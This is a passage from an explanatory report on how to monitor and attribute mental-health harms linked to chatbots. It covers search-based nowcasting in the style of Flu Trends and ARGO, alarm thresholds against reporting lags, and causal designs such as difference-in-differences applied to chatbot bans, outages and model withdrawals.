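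Questions about distress may move quickly from search engines to chatbots. They are often long and personal, and long searches fell the most in the Comscore data. "I" is the third most common first word in AI Mode questions, after "what" and "how". Chatbots are also available at night, when ChatGPT users with more symptoms of depression were especially active in the study by Sehgal and colleagues. About one in eight American adolescents and young adults had already asked generative AI for mental health advice, although that does not show how many of them searched less as a result.

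Other evidence suggests that some of these questions won't move to chatbots. Padilla and colleagues found that visits to education websites and to Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, fell, but they found no significant change in visits to Reddit. They think people value other people's experiences on personal matters. People looking for a support group may likewise keep using search.

Some of the people a monitor hopes to detect are probably more likely than others to ask a chatbot instead of searching. A man who believes that ChatGPT is conscious is likely to ask ChatGPT about it. His wife, who has watched this happen, has good reason to distrust chatbots and may still use Google. Search terms that relatives would type, such as "husband thinks ChatGPT is alive", may therefore lose less of their value for monitoring than terms that affected users would type. This is a guess, but researchers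 could test it by asking families where they first looked for help.

### Possible corrections

The most direct remedy is a panel study that records both searches and chatbot conversations. Researchers could then see how many distress-related questions had moved from search engines to chatbots and adjust the query share to match. The browser software that Gholami and colleagues use saves the full content of pages, so it captures both searches and questions to chatbots. They plan to recruit 1,200 people.

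A panel of that size could measure only broad categories. If each person made 33 searches a week and one in 200 concerned mental health, the panel would produce about 200 such searches a week, with a random error of at least 7%. It might record none about chatbot delusions. The participants came mostly through Facebook advertisements and had to use Chrome on a Windows computer. In the United States, 75% of AI use takes place in mobile apps, according to Graphite's *Five Percent*, and a desktop browser extension can't record it. People in serious distress may also be less willing to let researchers record their browsing.

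Surveys can cover phones and apps. A survey could ask people every few months where they took their most recent question about their mental health. If the proportion who used a search engine fell from 80% to 60%, researchers could estimate that a quarter of the searches had moved elsewhere. But in a survey of 1,000 people, perhaps 150 would have had such a question, so the 60% would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. The corrected estimate would then be uncertain by about 13%, which is more than many of the changes a monitor is supposed to detect. People also forget where they looked, and many use both search engines and chatbots. A survey that asked only about the most recent question would miss the drop if someone searched five times last year and once this year.

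A third method compares places with high and low chatbot use. Builders could choose a health problem that chatbots are unlikely to cause, such as back pain. If its query share fell by 10% more in high-use states than in low-use ones, they could divide the distress share in the high-use states by 0.9 to make up for the lost searches. This assumes that people take questions about panic attacks to a chatbot as readily as questions about back pain, and nobody has measured whether they do. High-use states may also have younger or richer populations whose searches were already changing in other ways.

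This comparison would not work with the distress terms themselves. If searches for "panic attack" rose 5% less in high-use states, the cause could be substitution alone, or substitution that hid an increase in panic attacks.

Until someone measures how fast distress-related questions are moving from search to chatbots, a monitor should publish a range of estimates. If anywhere from 10 to 40% of these questions may have moved, and total searches have fallen by 21.7%, then an unchanged share of distress-related searches is consistent with anything from a 13% fall in distress to a 31% rise.

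## Fitting the model, testing it and setting an alarm

Search data are worth using only if they improve on a baseline model, a simple forecast made from past official figures alone. Flu Trends often failed this test. Researchers later got good results by combining searches with recent official figures and refitting the model every week. This worked because the CDC published new flu figures within a week or two. Most records of the harms linked to chatbots take much longer to appear.

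### Beating last week's figure

In 2014, Lazer and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Flu Trends was off by an average of 0.486 percentage points. A projection from older CDC figures and the time of year, with no search data, was off by 0.311. A model that combined the two, and also allowed for Flu Trends' own recent errors, was off by 0.232. The projection from old figures was more accurate than Flu Trends alone, but adding Flu Trends to it cut the error by a quarter.

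The combination worked partly because a Flu Trends estimate that was too high one week was usually too high the next. A model that included last week's error could therefore remove much of this week's error.

An even simpler baseline also did better than Flu Trends. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) tested the "recency heuristic", which assumes that this week's figure will equal the latest one published. From March 2007 to August 2015, its average error was 0.20 points, compared with 0.38 for Flu Trends. The CDC published each week's figure on the following Friday, so the heuristic was only a week behind, and flu changes little from one week to the next.

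Katsikopoulos and colleagues present this as a case for simple rules over complex models. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, replies that what matters is how quickly a forecast adapts. Suppose the usual level of an illness jumps from 2% to 4% and stays there. A model with a built-in average of 2% will forecast too low every week until someone refits it, whereas the recency heuristic will be wrong once. But the heuristic also copies any random error in last week's figure and falls behind whenever an epidemic is growing fast. If cases doubled every week, its estimate would always be half the true number.

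In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, Preis and Moat (2014) refitted two models every week so that both could adapt to new data. The baseline used past CDC figures, and the other model added Flu Trends. When they fitted the models to the previous 16 weeks, adding Flu Trends reduced the average error by 21.3%. The reduction was 16.0% with 32 weeks of data and 52.7% with four.

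The 52.7% improvement is large mainly because the baseline fitted to four weeks of data was poor. That baseline had a median error of 0.137 points, compared with 0.095 for the one fitted to 32 weeks. The model with Flu Trends was also more accurate with 32 weeks of data than with four. A builder who reports a percentage improvement should therefore measure it against the best baseline available.

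### Refitting the model every week

Google revised Flu Trends by hand, with years between revisions. In *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn from (an External Revision to) Google*, Santillana, Zhang and colleagues instead refitted a model of 100 search terms every week as new CDC figures came out. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, their model estimated 7.7% when the CDC's figure was 6.1%. Two weeks later, once the CDC's figures showed the error, the refitting changed the weights of dozens of terms.

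Yang and colleagues added past illness to this approach. Their model, ARGO (AutoRegression with GOogle search data), is:

y(t) = μ + α1 × y(t−1) + … + α52 × y(t−52) + β1 × X1(t) + … + β100 × X100(t) + error

Here y(t) is the logit of the CDC's percentage in week t, and each X is the logarithm of how often people searched for one of 100 terms that week. The α's are the weights on the past year's illness levels, the β's are the weights on current searches, and μ is a constant.

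ARGO has 153 coefficients, but Yang and colleagues fitted it to only the latest 104 weeks. With more coefficients than weeks, ordinary fitting could match the past perfectly in countless ways, most of them useless for the next week. They therefore chose the coefficients that minimise:

sum of squared errors + λ × (|α1| + … + |α52| + |β1| + … + |β100|)

The second part is a penalty on large coefficients, and λ sets its strength. A term keeps a weight only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. In the simplest case, with one coefficient whose best unpenalised value is b, the method minimises (b − β)² + λ|β|. If λ is 0.4, a coefficient of 0.5 shrinks to 0.3, and one of 0.15 shrinks to exactly zero, which removes the term. A penalty of λβ² would shrink the weaker coefficient only to 0.11.

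Each week, Yang and colleagues dropped the oldest week of data, added the newest and refitted the model. The model kept an average of 14 of the 100 search terms. The penalty often reduced the weights of seasonal terms such as "march vacation" to zero.

The table shows each method's average error divided by the average error from repeating the CDC's figure from the week before. A value below 1 means the method was more accurate than that baseline.

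| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2010–11 | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu Trends | 1.83 | 1.26 | 3.28 | 5.03 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Searches refitted weekly (Santillana and colleagues) | 1.05 | 1.01 | 2.21 | 1.03 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Last three CDC figures, refitted weekly | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Flu Trends plus last three CDC figures | 0.89 | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
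| ARGO | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

ARGO was off by an average of about 0.13 points, compared with 0.20 for repeating last week's figure. A model refitted weekly without past illness figures did much better than Flu Trends, but over the whole period it did slightly worse than repeating last week's figure. ARGO did better because past figures keep its estimate near the right level and searches respond to sudden changes.

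Past flu figures and search data can each still distort ARGO's estimates for a short time. When swine flu broke out in spring 2009, the past figures made ARGO's estimate too low, and the next week's refitting moved some weight to searches. In 2012–13, a surge in searches made ARGO miss the peak by one week, compared with about four weeks for Flu Trends.

Yang and colleagues designed ARGO in 2015, after Flu Trends' failures were widely known, so its design benefited from hindsight even though each estimate used only current searches and data from earlier weeks. They also warn that a sudden change to Google's search engine would make ARGO less accurate until refitting had adjusted for it.

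### Whether critics judged Flu Trends too harshly

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected Flu Trends' published estimates using a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. Its inputs were Flu Trends' estimate for the current week and, for the previous three weeks, both Flu Trends' estimates and the CDC's figures. If Flu Trends' recent estimates had been twice the CDC's figures, the method could learn to reduce the new estimate accordingly.

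The correction cut the mean squared error by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215, over four seasons between 2010 and 2015, excluding 2012–13. For 2012–13, the abstract reports a reduction of 80%, but the paper's errors fell from 5.753 to 0.617, which is a reduction of 89%. Squaring the errors exaggerates the gains. The typical error, measured in percentage points, fell by about 25% in the ordinary seasons and 67% in 2012–13.

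Kandula and Shaman also argue that critics judged Flu Trends too harshly. Most studies compared it with the CDC's final figures, which took at least two or three weeks to settle because some clinics reported late. Officials at the time had only provisional figures, which also contained errors. A fairer test would measure how much less accurate Flu Trends was than those provisional figures.

Outside 2012–13, Flu Trends was still clearly worse than the provisional figures, with a mean squared error 2.5 times as large by Kandula and Shaman's own calculation. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated their test with the figures the CDC had first released, the recency heuristic's average error rose to 0.27 points, but Flu Trends' was 0.42 for the same weeks.

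Kandula and Shaman are more convincing when they say that Google meant Flu Trends to supplement official figures, and that critics should have tested it as a supplement. When they added the corrected estimates to a model that forecast flu one to four weeks ahead, its mean squared error fell from 0.761 to 0.605.

The paper's tables show that the corrected estimates had a larger error than the CDC's own first figures in four of the five seasons, so the paper goes too far in saying that the estimates were more accurate. The corrected estimates were more accurate than forecasts made from the previous weeks' provisional figures. This comparison is more useful because the CDC's first figure for a week came out six days after the week ended.

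### Use by health agencies

England has the clearest example of an official search-based nowcast. Public Health England's *Flu detectors* (2020) describes FluDetector, a system built with University College London that estimated flu-like illness from a sample of 10 to 15% of Google searches. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) has since replaced Public Health England. UKHSA's *Data quality report*, which explains the sources behind England's national flu reports, still had an entry for FluDetector in October 2025.

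Search data probably have at most a small role in UKHSA's flu surveillance. UKHSA's *How we monitor flu and other respiratory viruses each winter* (2024) describes only FluSurvey under internet-based surveillance, a website where volunteers report their symptoms each week. It is unclear whether FluDetector still produces estimates. In the United States, Kandula and Shaman ran search-based nowcasts during the severe flu seasons of 2017–18 and 2018–19 and reported no large errors.

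### When official figures arrive late

Refitting can correct a model only after an official figure shows that an estimate was wrong. The table gives the number of weekly estimates a monitor would issue before the first one could be checked against an official figure.

| Reference data | Reporting lag | Estimates issued before the first check |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits, much of the United States | About a day | At most 1 |
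| Doctor visits for flu, United States | 1 to 2 weeks | 1 to 2 |
| Suicide deaths, United States, provisional | About 7 months | About 30 |
| Hospital admissions for self-harm, Canada | 6 to 12 months | 26 to 52 |
| Suicide deaths, United States, final | 1 to 2 years | 52 to 104 |
| Suicide deaths, Canada | Up to 2 years | Up to 104 |

One late figure is rarely enough to show that something has changed. Suppose a new chatbot changes how people search, and the monitor's estimates become 10% too high. If random errors are also about 10%, averaging over four weeks reduces them to about 5%, so the bias would take about four weeks of checked estimates to stand out. By then the monitor would have issued four or five wrong estimates if it were checked against flu data, but about 33 if it were checked against provisional death counts, and the developer might have replaced the chatbot in the meantime.

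A long lag also weakens the baseline. ARGO relies on last week's figure, and a version for suicide would have to do without the latest 30. The value of an old figure depends on how quickly the thing it measures changes. Suppose the correlation between figures one week apart is 0.95, between figures two weeks apart 0.95², and so on. If σ is the usual spread of the figures around their long-run average, the typical error from repeating a figure that is k weeks old is:

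error = σ × √(2 × (1 − 0.95^k))

This error is 0.32σ for a figure one week old and 1.25σ for one 30 weeks old. Using the long-run average instead would give an error of σ, so the average is the better baseline once the figure is more than about 14 weeks old. Search data can therefore help more when official figures are late, but errors in the model also last longer.

In *Estimating national and state-level suicide deaths using a novel online symptom search*, Sumner, Alic and colleagues at the CDC used a Google dataset that groups searches into 422 symptoms and health conditions. They fitted models to suicide deaths in 2018, used 2019 to choose between them, and then estimated deaths for 2020. The estimate from a model with five symptoms chosen by experts, such as depression and self-harm, was 3.9% too low, compared with 7.2% too high for a baseline that used only past deaths.

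Using the 2019 total as the estimate for 2020 would have been slightly more accurate than either, with an error of 3.3%. The paper's results for 2019 imply about 47,000 deaths that year, compared with 45,477 in 2020. The monthly results were also less encouraging than the total. In many states the model showed suicides falling in mid-2020, but the death records later showed no such fall.

Sumner and colleagues also fitted a model with all 422 symptoms, using the same kind of penalty as ARGO. It overestimated deaths by 28.5%. Castle argues that strict selection prevents overfitting even when there are very many candidate variables. With 10,000 irrelevant variables and a significance threshold of 0.0001, only one should be selected on average. That calculation assumes the significance tests are reliable, but they often aren't when the data cover a short period or every series is rising. Sumner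 and colleagues had one year of data for fitting and could not refit the model as 2020 went on.

Data on chatbot harm look more like this than like flu data. A penalty is still worth using, but the model's builders should apply it to a short list of terms chosen in advance.

### Faster but weaker sources

Emergency visits are the obvious way to shorten the lag. In Choi and colleagues' study of weekly American suicides, estimates based on emergency visits had smaller errors than those based on past deaths or Google searches. Adding data from Google, YouTube, Reddit and Twitter to past deaths left the typical error at about 80 deaths a week, but using the four online sources without past deaths gave an error of 52. Both figures are root mean squared errors, which count large misses more heavily. The combined model probably relied too much on past deaths, which were a poor guide in 2017.

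The CDC already uses emergency records to follow these problems. Zwald, Holland and colleagues, in *Syndromic Surveillance of Suicidal Ideation and Self-Directed Violence*, used them to track visits for suicidal thoughts and self-harm in 2017 and 2018. But visits can change even when distress does not. UKHSA's *Syndromic surveillance summary* (2026) advises caution with figures for the first week of January, because a public holiday can change access to health services.

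Visits and deaths can also move in opposite directions. Sumner and colleagues note that the rate of emergency visits for suicide attempts rose in the United States after the pandemic began, while the suicide rate fell from 14.47 per 100,000 people in 2019 to 13.95 in 2020. A model of suicide deaths recalibrated on emergency visits would probably have shown deaths rising. It would be safer to say that the monitor estimates emergency visits, and to check separately whether deaths follow the same trend.

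Death records arrive slowly, but emergency records may arrive within a day, in which case a nowcast of the same visits would add almost nothing. Searches that mention chatbots could still give a separate warning, since most of the problems that prompt them would never lead to an emergency visit.

To measure dependence on chatbots, an agency could copy FluSurvey. In the 2023–24 season, FluSurvey had just over 2,500 registered volunteers, and about 63% of them reported in an average week. If 5% of a similar panel were dependent on a chatbot, one week's estimate would be uncertain by about 1.1 percentage points either way. That would be precise enough to check a model over several months. The volunteers might not resemble the rest of the population, but a panel with steady membership could still show a change in dependence.

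### A test protocol

A good test runs the monitor as it would have run in real use. The builders should write down the following steps before they see any results.

1. **Use the data as they stood at the time.** Preis and Moat used CDC figures downloaded in December 2013, after later revisions that nobody would have had when making the estimates. Yang and colleagues repeated their analysis with unrevised figures and found almost no difference, but suicide figures may change more. Search data need the same care. Yang and colleagues also downloaded Google Trends data on 25 days and ran ARGO on each version.

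2. **Predict one week at a time.** For each week, fit the model only to official figures that had already appeared, make an estimate, then move forward a week. If deaths take 30 weeks to appear, the fitting must stop 30 weeks before the estimate. The baseline must follow the same rule.

3. **Measure errors in level as well as correlation.** A high correlation can hide estimates that are far too low, as Olson and colleagues found for spring 2009. It can also make a trivial method look excellent. In Yang and colleagues' data, simply repeating last week's flu figure gave a correlation of 0.96 with the true series.

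4. **Test whether the model follows changes.** Choi and colleagues chose their models by correlation because officials care about rises and falls. The correlation between weekly changes measures this more directly. It was 0.44 for repeating last week's flu figure and 0.76 for ARGO.

5. **Report each period separately.** Over six years, Flu Trends' average error was 1.8 times that of repeating last week's figure, but in 2012–13 it was five times as large. For chatbots, the periods should include the months after major model releases, months with heavy news coverage and months with little of either.

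6. **Set a stopping rule in advance.** The agency might suspend its estimates if they were less accurate than the baseline over the last 12 weeks it could check, or if eight in a row were wrong in the same direction.

The second version of the stopping rule would have applied to Flu Trends before its worst error. Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011. The eighth high estimate in a row would probably have come early in that period. Even if the eight exceptions had been spread out to delay it as long as possible, it would have come in the week of 30 December 2012, two weeks before the worst error.

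With provisional death records, the same rule could not take effect until about nine months after the errors began. Until then, the agency would need other reasons to stop, such as a known change to Google's data or a sudden jump in the comparison terms.

### Setting the alarm

Even without timely reference data, the agency can watch for unusual rises in searches, but it has to decide how unusual a rise must be to set off the alarm. With a 5% threshold, a term sets off the alarm when its value is higher than chance would produce in 95% of ordinary weeks.

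If the monitor checks 30 terms every week, it makes 30 × 52 = 1,560 checks a year. Even if nothing changed, a 5% threshold would give 1,560 × 0.05 = 78 false alarms a year, and a 0.1% threshold about 1.6. If the terms varied independently, at least one would set off the 5% alarm in 79% of weeks, and the agency's staff would soon learn to ignore it.

The stricter threshold makes the alarm miss more harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot update causes 40 extra emergency visits a week and raises searches for one term by two standard deviations. The next table shows how long the alarm would take to go off, assuming that the random part of the searches is normally distributed and independent from week to week.

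| Threshold | Rise needed (standard deviations) | False alarms a year | Chance of detection each week | Average wait | Extra visits by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 78 | 64% | 1.6 weeks | 63 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 16 | 37% | 2.7 weeks | 108 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 1.6 | 14% | 7.3 weeks | 290 |

Lowering the alarm threshold from 5% to 0.1% removes about 76 false alarms a year. If there is one such update a year, the lower threshold also allows about 227 more visits before anyone notices, or about three for each false alarm avoided. Whether that is worth it depends on how much an investigation costs and whether anyone could act on the result, since an early alarm prevents nothing if the chatbot's maker takes two months to respond.

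Requiring a term to pass the 5% threshold two weeks in a row is a reasonable compromise. It would give about four false alarms a year and detect the same update after four weeks on average. A single-week threshold set to give as many false alarms would take nearly five weeks. Waiting for a second week would also remove many jumps caused by news, since most of those in Google's flu data lasted three to seven days. But random variation in searches often carries over from one week to the next, so false alarms would be more common than the calculated four a year.

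Combining the 30 terms into one index helps less than one might expect, because searches about AI tend to move together. If every term rose by half a standard deviation and their random variation were independent, the average would rise by 2.7 of its own standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of terms, it would rise by only 0.7. A combined index would therefore mostly pick up changes in general interest in AI.

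These figures include only false alarms due to chance. A big lawsuit could push searches for a term above any of the thresholds, so the agency needs a way to check an alarm before announcing it. UKHSA's *National flu and COVID-19 surveillance report* (2026) describes some of its activity thresholds as experimental and weighs them alongside expert opinion and other data.

A chatbot monitor could use a loose threshold to start an internal check and a strict one to issue a public warning. During the check, staff would download the data again, look at the comparison terms and news coverage, and ask hospitals whether they had seen more cases. In a region that typically has 400 emergency visits for self-harm a week, the 40 extra visits in this example would be twice the usual random variation, so emergency records might confirm the alarm within a few weeks.

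## Telling whether chatbots caused a change

If emergency records confirm an alarm, more people are in distress, but chatbots may not be the cause. Even a perfect weekly count would show only that the number had changed. To tell whether chatbots caused the change, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without them, usually by comparing people, places or periods that differ in chatbot use and little else.

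### Other explanations for a rise

Other causes of distress change over the same years as chatbot use. American suicide rates rose by 37% between 2000 and 2018 and have stayed near record highs, according to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. ChatGPT came out in 2022, so it cannot have contributed to that rise, but whatever did may still be causing distress. Confounding occurs when an outside cause affects both chatbot use and distress. Losing a job, for example, can make someone unhappy and also give them more time to talk to a chatbot.

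Distress can also lead people to use chatbots (reverse causation). Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people developing psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Some would therefore start using a chatbot heavily because they were already ill, even if the chatbot then made them worse.

The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in four countries up to four times over a year to test whether loneliness leads people to use chatbots, or chatbot use makes people lonelier. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for company or advice four months later, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. When Folk and Dunn used a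 broader measure of social connection, only the link from feeling less connected to later chatbot use remained. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory, and fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys.

Comparing regions creates another problem, because a pattern across regions may not hold for the individuals in them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people in a city use chatbots and 12% are in distress, compared with 20% and 8% in a rural area. These totals would make chatbots look harmful even if users were less likely to be in distress than non-users in both places. For example, the totals would be the same if 11% of users and 13.5% of non-users were in distress in the city, and 7% of users and 8.25% of non-users in the rural area.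 City life, or something that goes with it, would then explain the difference between the regions. Google Trends offers only regional totals, so it cannot rule this out.

### How many deaths would stand out

The United States has recently recorded about 49,000 suicides a year, or 942 a week. Chance alone moves the weekly total by about 31 deaths (the square root of 942), or 3%. If chatbots caused 500 extra suicides a year, they would add about 10 a week, far too few to notice in the weekly totals.

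Chance matters less over a whole year. Random variation in an annual total of 49,000 suicides is about 221, so 500 extra deaths, an increase of about 1%, would be more than twice that. But suicides also rise and fall for other reasons. The American total fell by about 3% in 2020 and rose by about 5% in 2021, so a 1% increase would not stand out.

The table repeats the calculation for people aged 15 to 24, who account for roughly 6,000 suicides a year. It assumes that 200 of the 500 extra deaths are in this group. The last row allows for both chance and ordinary year-to-year changes of 3%. A result usually has to reach about 2 to be convincing.

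| | All ages | Ages 15–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides a year | 49,000 | 6,000 |
| Extra deaths | 500 | 200 |
| Increase | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Chance variation in a week | 3.3% | 9.3% |
| Chance variation in a year | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Extra deaths ÷ chance variation in a year | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Extra deaths ÷ all variation in a year | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Looking at the narrower group triples the last figure only because the example puts so many of the deaths there. If the 500 deaths were spread evenly, about 61 would be in this age group, fewer than the 77 by which the group's total varies by chance. Narrowing the group also makes weekly figures noisier. Suicides among the young can also change much faster than the national total. Romer noted that the rate among males aged 15 to 19 rose by 20% in a single year. If ordinary changes in the age group were 8% rather than 3%, the last figure would fall to 0.4.

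Looking at a narrower group does not reveal the cause either. Social media, school and the job market all affect young people differently from their parents, so 200 extra deaths could have many explanations.

The harm might not appear in the total if chatbots also prevented suicides. People may fare differently depending on how they use chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that heavier users reported higher well-being overall, but that people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, particularly if they used them intensively. An average over all users would hide the second group's lower well-being.

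### Events that suddenly changed access

Sudden changes in access to chatbots can help, because they affect many people at once for reasons that may have little to do with those people's health. Researchers call such events natural experiments.

| Event | Who was exposed | How long | Possible comparison | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service outage | Everyone using that service | Usually hours | The same hours in other weeks | People switched to Google or another chatbot |
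| Italy's ChatGPT ban | ChatGPT users in Italy | About four weeks in April 2023 | Neighbouring countries | Easter, and tools for evading the ban |
| Release of GPT-4o | ChatGPT users worldwide | From May 2024 | Places with few ChatGPT users | The number of users grew quickly |
| Withdrawal of GPT-4o | People who used that model | In stages from August 2025 | Users of other chatbots | GPT-5 replaced it |
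| Character.AI's age limit | Users under 18 | From late November 2025 | Users aged 18 or 19 | Teenagers could move to other apps |

Chatbot outages are frequent and nobody chooses their timing, but they are short. About 17 Americans die by suicide in an average three-hour period, and that number varies by about a quarter through chance. Pooling 100 three-hour outages would reduce the variation to about 2.4%. But a delusion that took months to form is unlikely to disappear within a few hours.

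Outsiders may also struggle to tell how many people an outage affected. *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* (2026) examined commercial estimates of the visits that search engines send to other websites. The estimates showed no visible drop on the days of two widely reported failures, Google's on 1 May 2024 and Bing's on 23 May. Estimates of chatbot traffic could also miss an outage.

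Italy's ban lasted longer but came early, when far fewer people used ChatGPT. Italy has roughly 4,000 suicides a year, or about 300 in four weeks, and that four-week number varies by about 6% by chance. If 5% of Italians used ChatGPT and the ban cut their risk of suicide by a fifth, total suicides would fall by only 1%, which is too small to distinguish from chance variation.

GPT-4o reached a much larger population, but almost everywhere at the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group that went without it. Its withdrawal was more uneven. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, then temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests, and it ended other companies' access to GPT-4o in February 2026 (*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026)). Comparing paying and free users could be misleading, because the people most attached to GPT-4o may have started paying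 to get it back.

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters and is popular with teenagers. Its age limit allows the best comparison, because hospital and death records include age, and 17-year-olds resemble 18-year-olds in most other ways. But those records do not show who used the app, and some teenagers lie about their age. Other rules changed at about the same time. Australia barred under-16s from the main social media sites on 10 December 2025, and California's law on companion chatbots took effect three weeks later.

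Companies also choose when to make many of these changes. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company altered or removed a chatbot that people used for companionship. In half of these cases, the company acted for safety or regulatory reasons. Character.AI, for example, acted under legal and regulatory pressure after a 14-year-old user's suicide. If companies intervene when publicity and distress are unusually high, distress may fall afterwards anyway, and researchers could wrongly attribute the fall to the restriction.

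Losing a chatbot might also cause distress even if using it was harmful, just as smokers feel worse for a while after they quit. Someone dependent on a chatbot might be more distressed the week it disappears but less distressed six months later.

### Comparing two changes

Difference-in-differences is the standard way to analyse such events. It compares the change in an affected place with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. In this invented example, one country blocks a chatbot for four weeks and its neighbour does not. The search figures for both countries come from the same request, so they share a scale.

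| | Blocked country, before | Blocked country, during | Neighbour, before | Neighbour, during | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches about distress (index) | 50 | 56 | 40 | 42 | +4 |
| Searches about back pain (index) | 60 | 64 | 45 | 45 | +4 |
| Emergency visits for self-harm a week | 400 | 410 | 300 | 310 | 0 |

Searches about distress rose by 6 points in the blocked country and 2 in its neighbour. The neighbour's rise is used to estimate how much searches would have risen anyway, perhaps because of school exams, so the estimated effect of the block is 6 − 2 = 4 points. The countries can start at different levels, but the method assumes that searches in both would have changed by the same amount without the block. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether searches in the two countries changed by similar amounts in earlier months.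 If they did, the assumption is more believable.

The rise in the first row most likely happened because people who could no longer ask the chatbot went back to Google, not because losing it distressed them. Searches about back pain also rose by 4 points, and blocking a chatbot should not cause back pain. Emergency visits, which do not depend on where people look for information, rose equally in both countries.

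A launch would cause the opposite error, because the places that adopted the new chatbot fastest would seem to become healthier. A study of an outage, a ban or a launch therefore needs an outcome other than searches, and also search terms that the event should not affect.

### Two answers from Italy's ban

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) applied difference-in-differences to the Italian ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, although they studied programmers' work rather than mental health. They compared users of the code-sharing website GitHub in Italy with users in Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished piece of software fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban. Activities that ChatGPT can't help with, such as adding a member to a project, did not change.

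Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. They studied more than 36,000 people, added Spain to the comparison, measured output more broadly, and found no significant effect on output overall. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to do productive work on a given day, but this effect soon shrank. They also repeated the analysis as if the ban had happened a week earlier, and then as if it had happened in the week before Easter 2022, and found little effect on either date.

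Both papers included sensible checks, but their results disagree because they studied different people and measured output differently. A team studying mental health would have even more choices to make, including which search terms, regions, ages and weeks to use, which is another reason to register those choices in advance.

The ban was also easy to evade. On the first working day, Italian searches about virtual private networks, which can get around national blocks, were 52 points higher on a 100-point index than the 2023 paper's model predicted without a ban. They averaged 21 points higher over the week. People who depended on ChatGPT had the most reason to evade the ban, so it may not have stopped the users who matter most to a study of harm. Rival chatbots also stayed available.

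### Evidence from Reddit

No published study seems to have used any of these events to measure mental health with search data or health records. The closest research uses posts on Reddit, a collection of public discussion forums.

Do and colleagues had enough data to analyse 19 of their 30 events. They used software to label 7.1 million posts and comments from forums about the affected chatbots, covering the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after. They projected the earlier trend forward and adjusted for activity in forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%. The odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. Suicidal expression increased much more when users lost something that sustained the relationship, such as GPT-4o itself.

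The results suggest that abrupt changes upset people, but probably exaggerate how much. The researchers included a change only if users lost access completely or there was evidence that they had reacted badly. An announcement can also bring upset people to a forum they rarely visit, which raises the share of distressed posts even if nobody feels worse.

Another weakness is that the software may mislabel posts. It was about 90% accurate in earlier tests, so if few posts express suicidal thoughts, most of the flagged ones could be false alarms. Angry posts saying that a company had "killed" a companion could also increase the count without any increase in suicidal thoughts.

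*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,984 people who took up Replika, a companion app, with three groups of Reddit users whose earlier posts were similar. The table gives the difference-in-differences estimates, in percent, comparing the year before someone first posted in a Replika forum with the year after.

| Type of language | Compared with users of ChatGPT and similar chatbots | Compared with users of voice assistants | Compared with people who did not post about AI assistants |
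|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |

All the estimates suggest harm, but the one for suicidal thoughts is more than twice as large with one comparison group as with another. The timing is also uncertain, since people may use Replika for months before they post about it. Yuan and colleagues collected people's whole posting histories, so the later year would include posts in the Replika forums, where loneliness is a natural subject. Someone who turns to Replika after a breakup might also have written more about loneliness anyway, and matching people on their earlier posts cannot remove a difference that begins on the day they join.

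### Cohort studies and trials

A cohort study follows the same people over time, so it can at least show whether chatbot use came before a decline in mental health. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users interacted less with other people. But the researchers measured companionship differently each time, asking users for their one main purpose for using the chatbots in the first survey and having them rate several purposes in the second.

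Before-and-after studies without a comparison group are weaker still. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 Americans with at least moderate depression or anxiety who were given a specialised chatbot. Their symptoms fell considerably within 10 weeks. But people often sign up for help when they feel worst, and many would have improved without it. Some of the researchers also work for the company that makes the chatbot.

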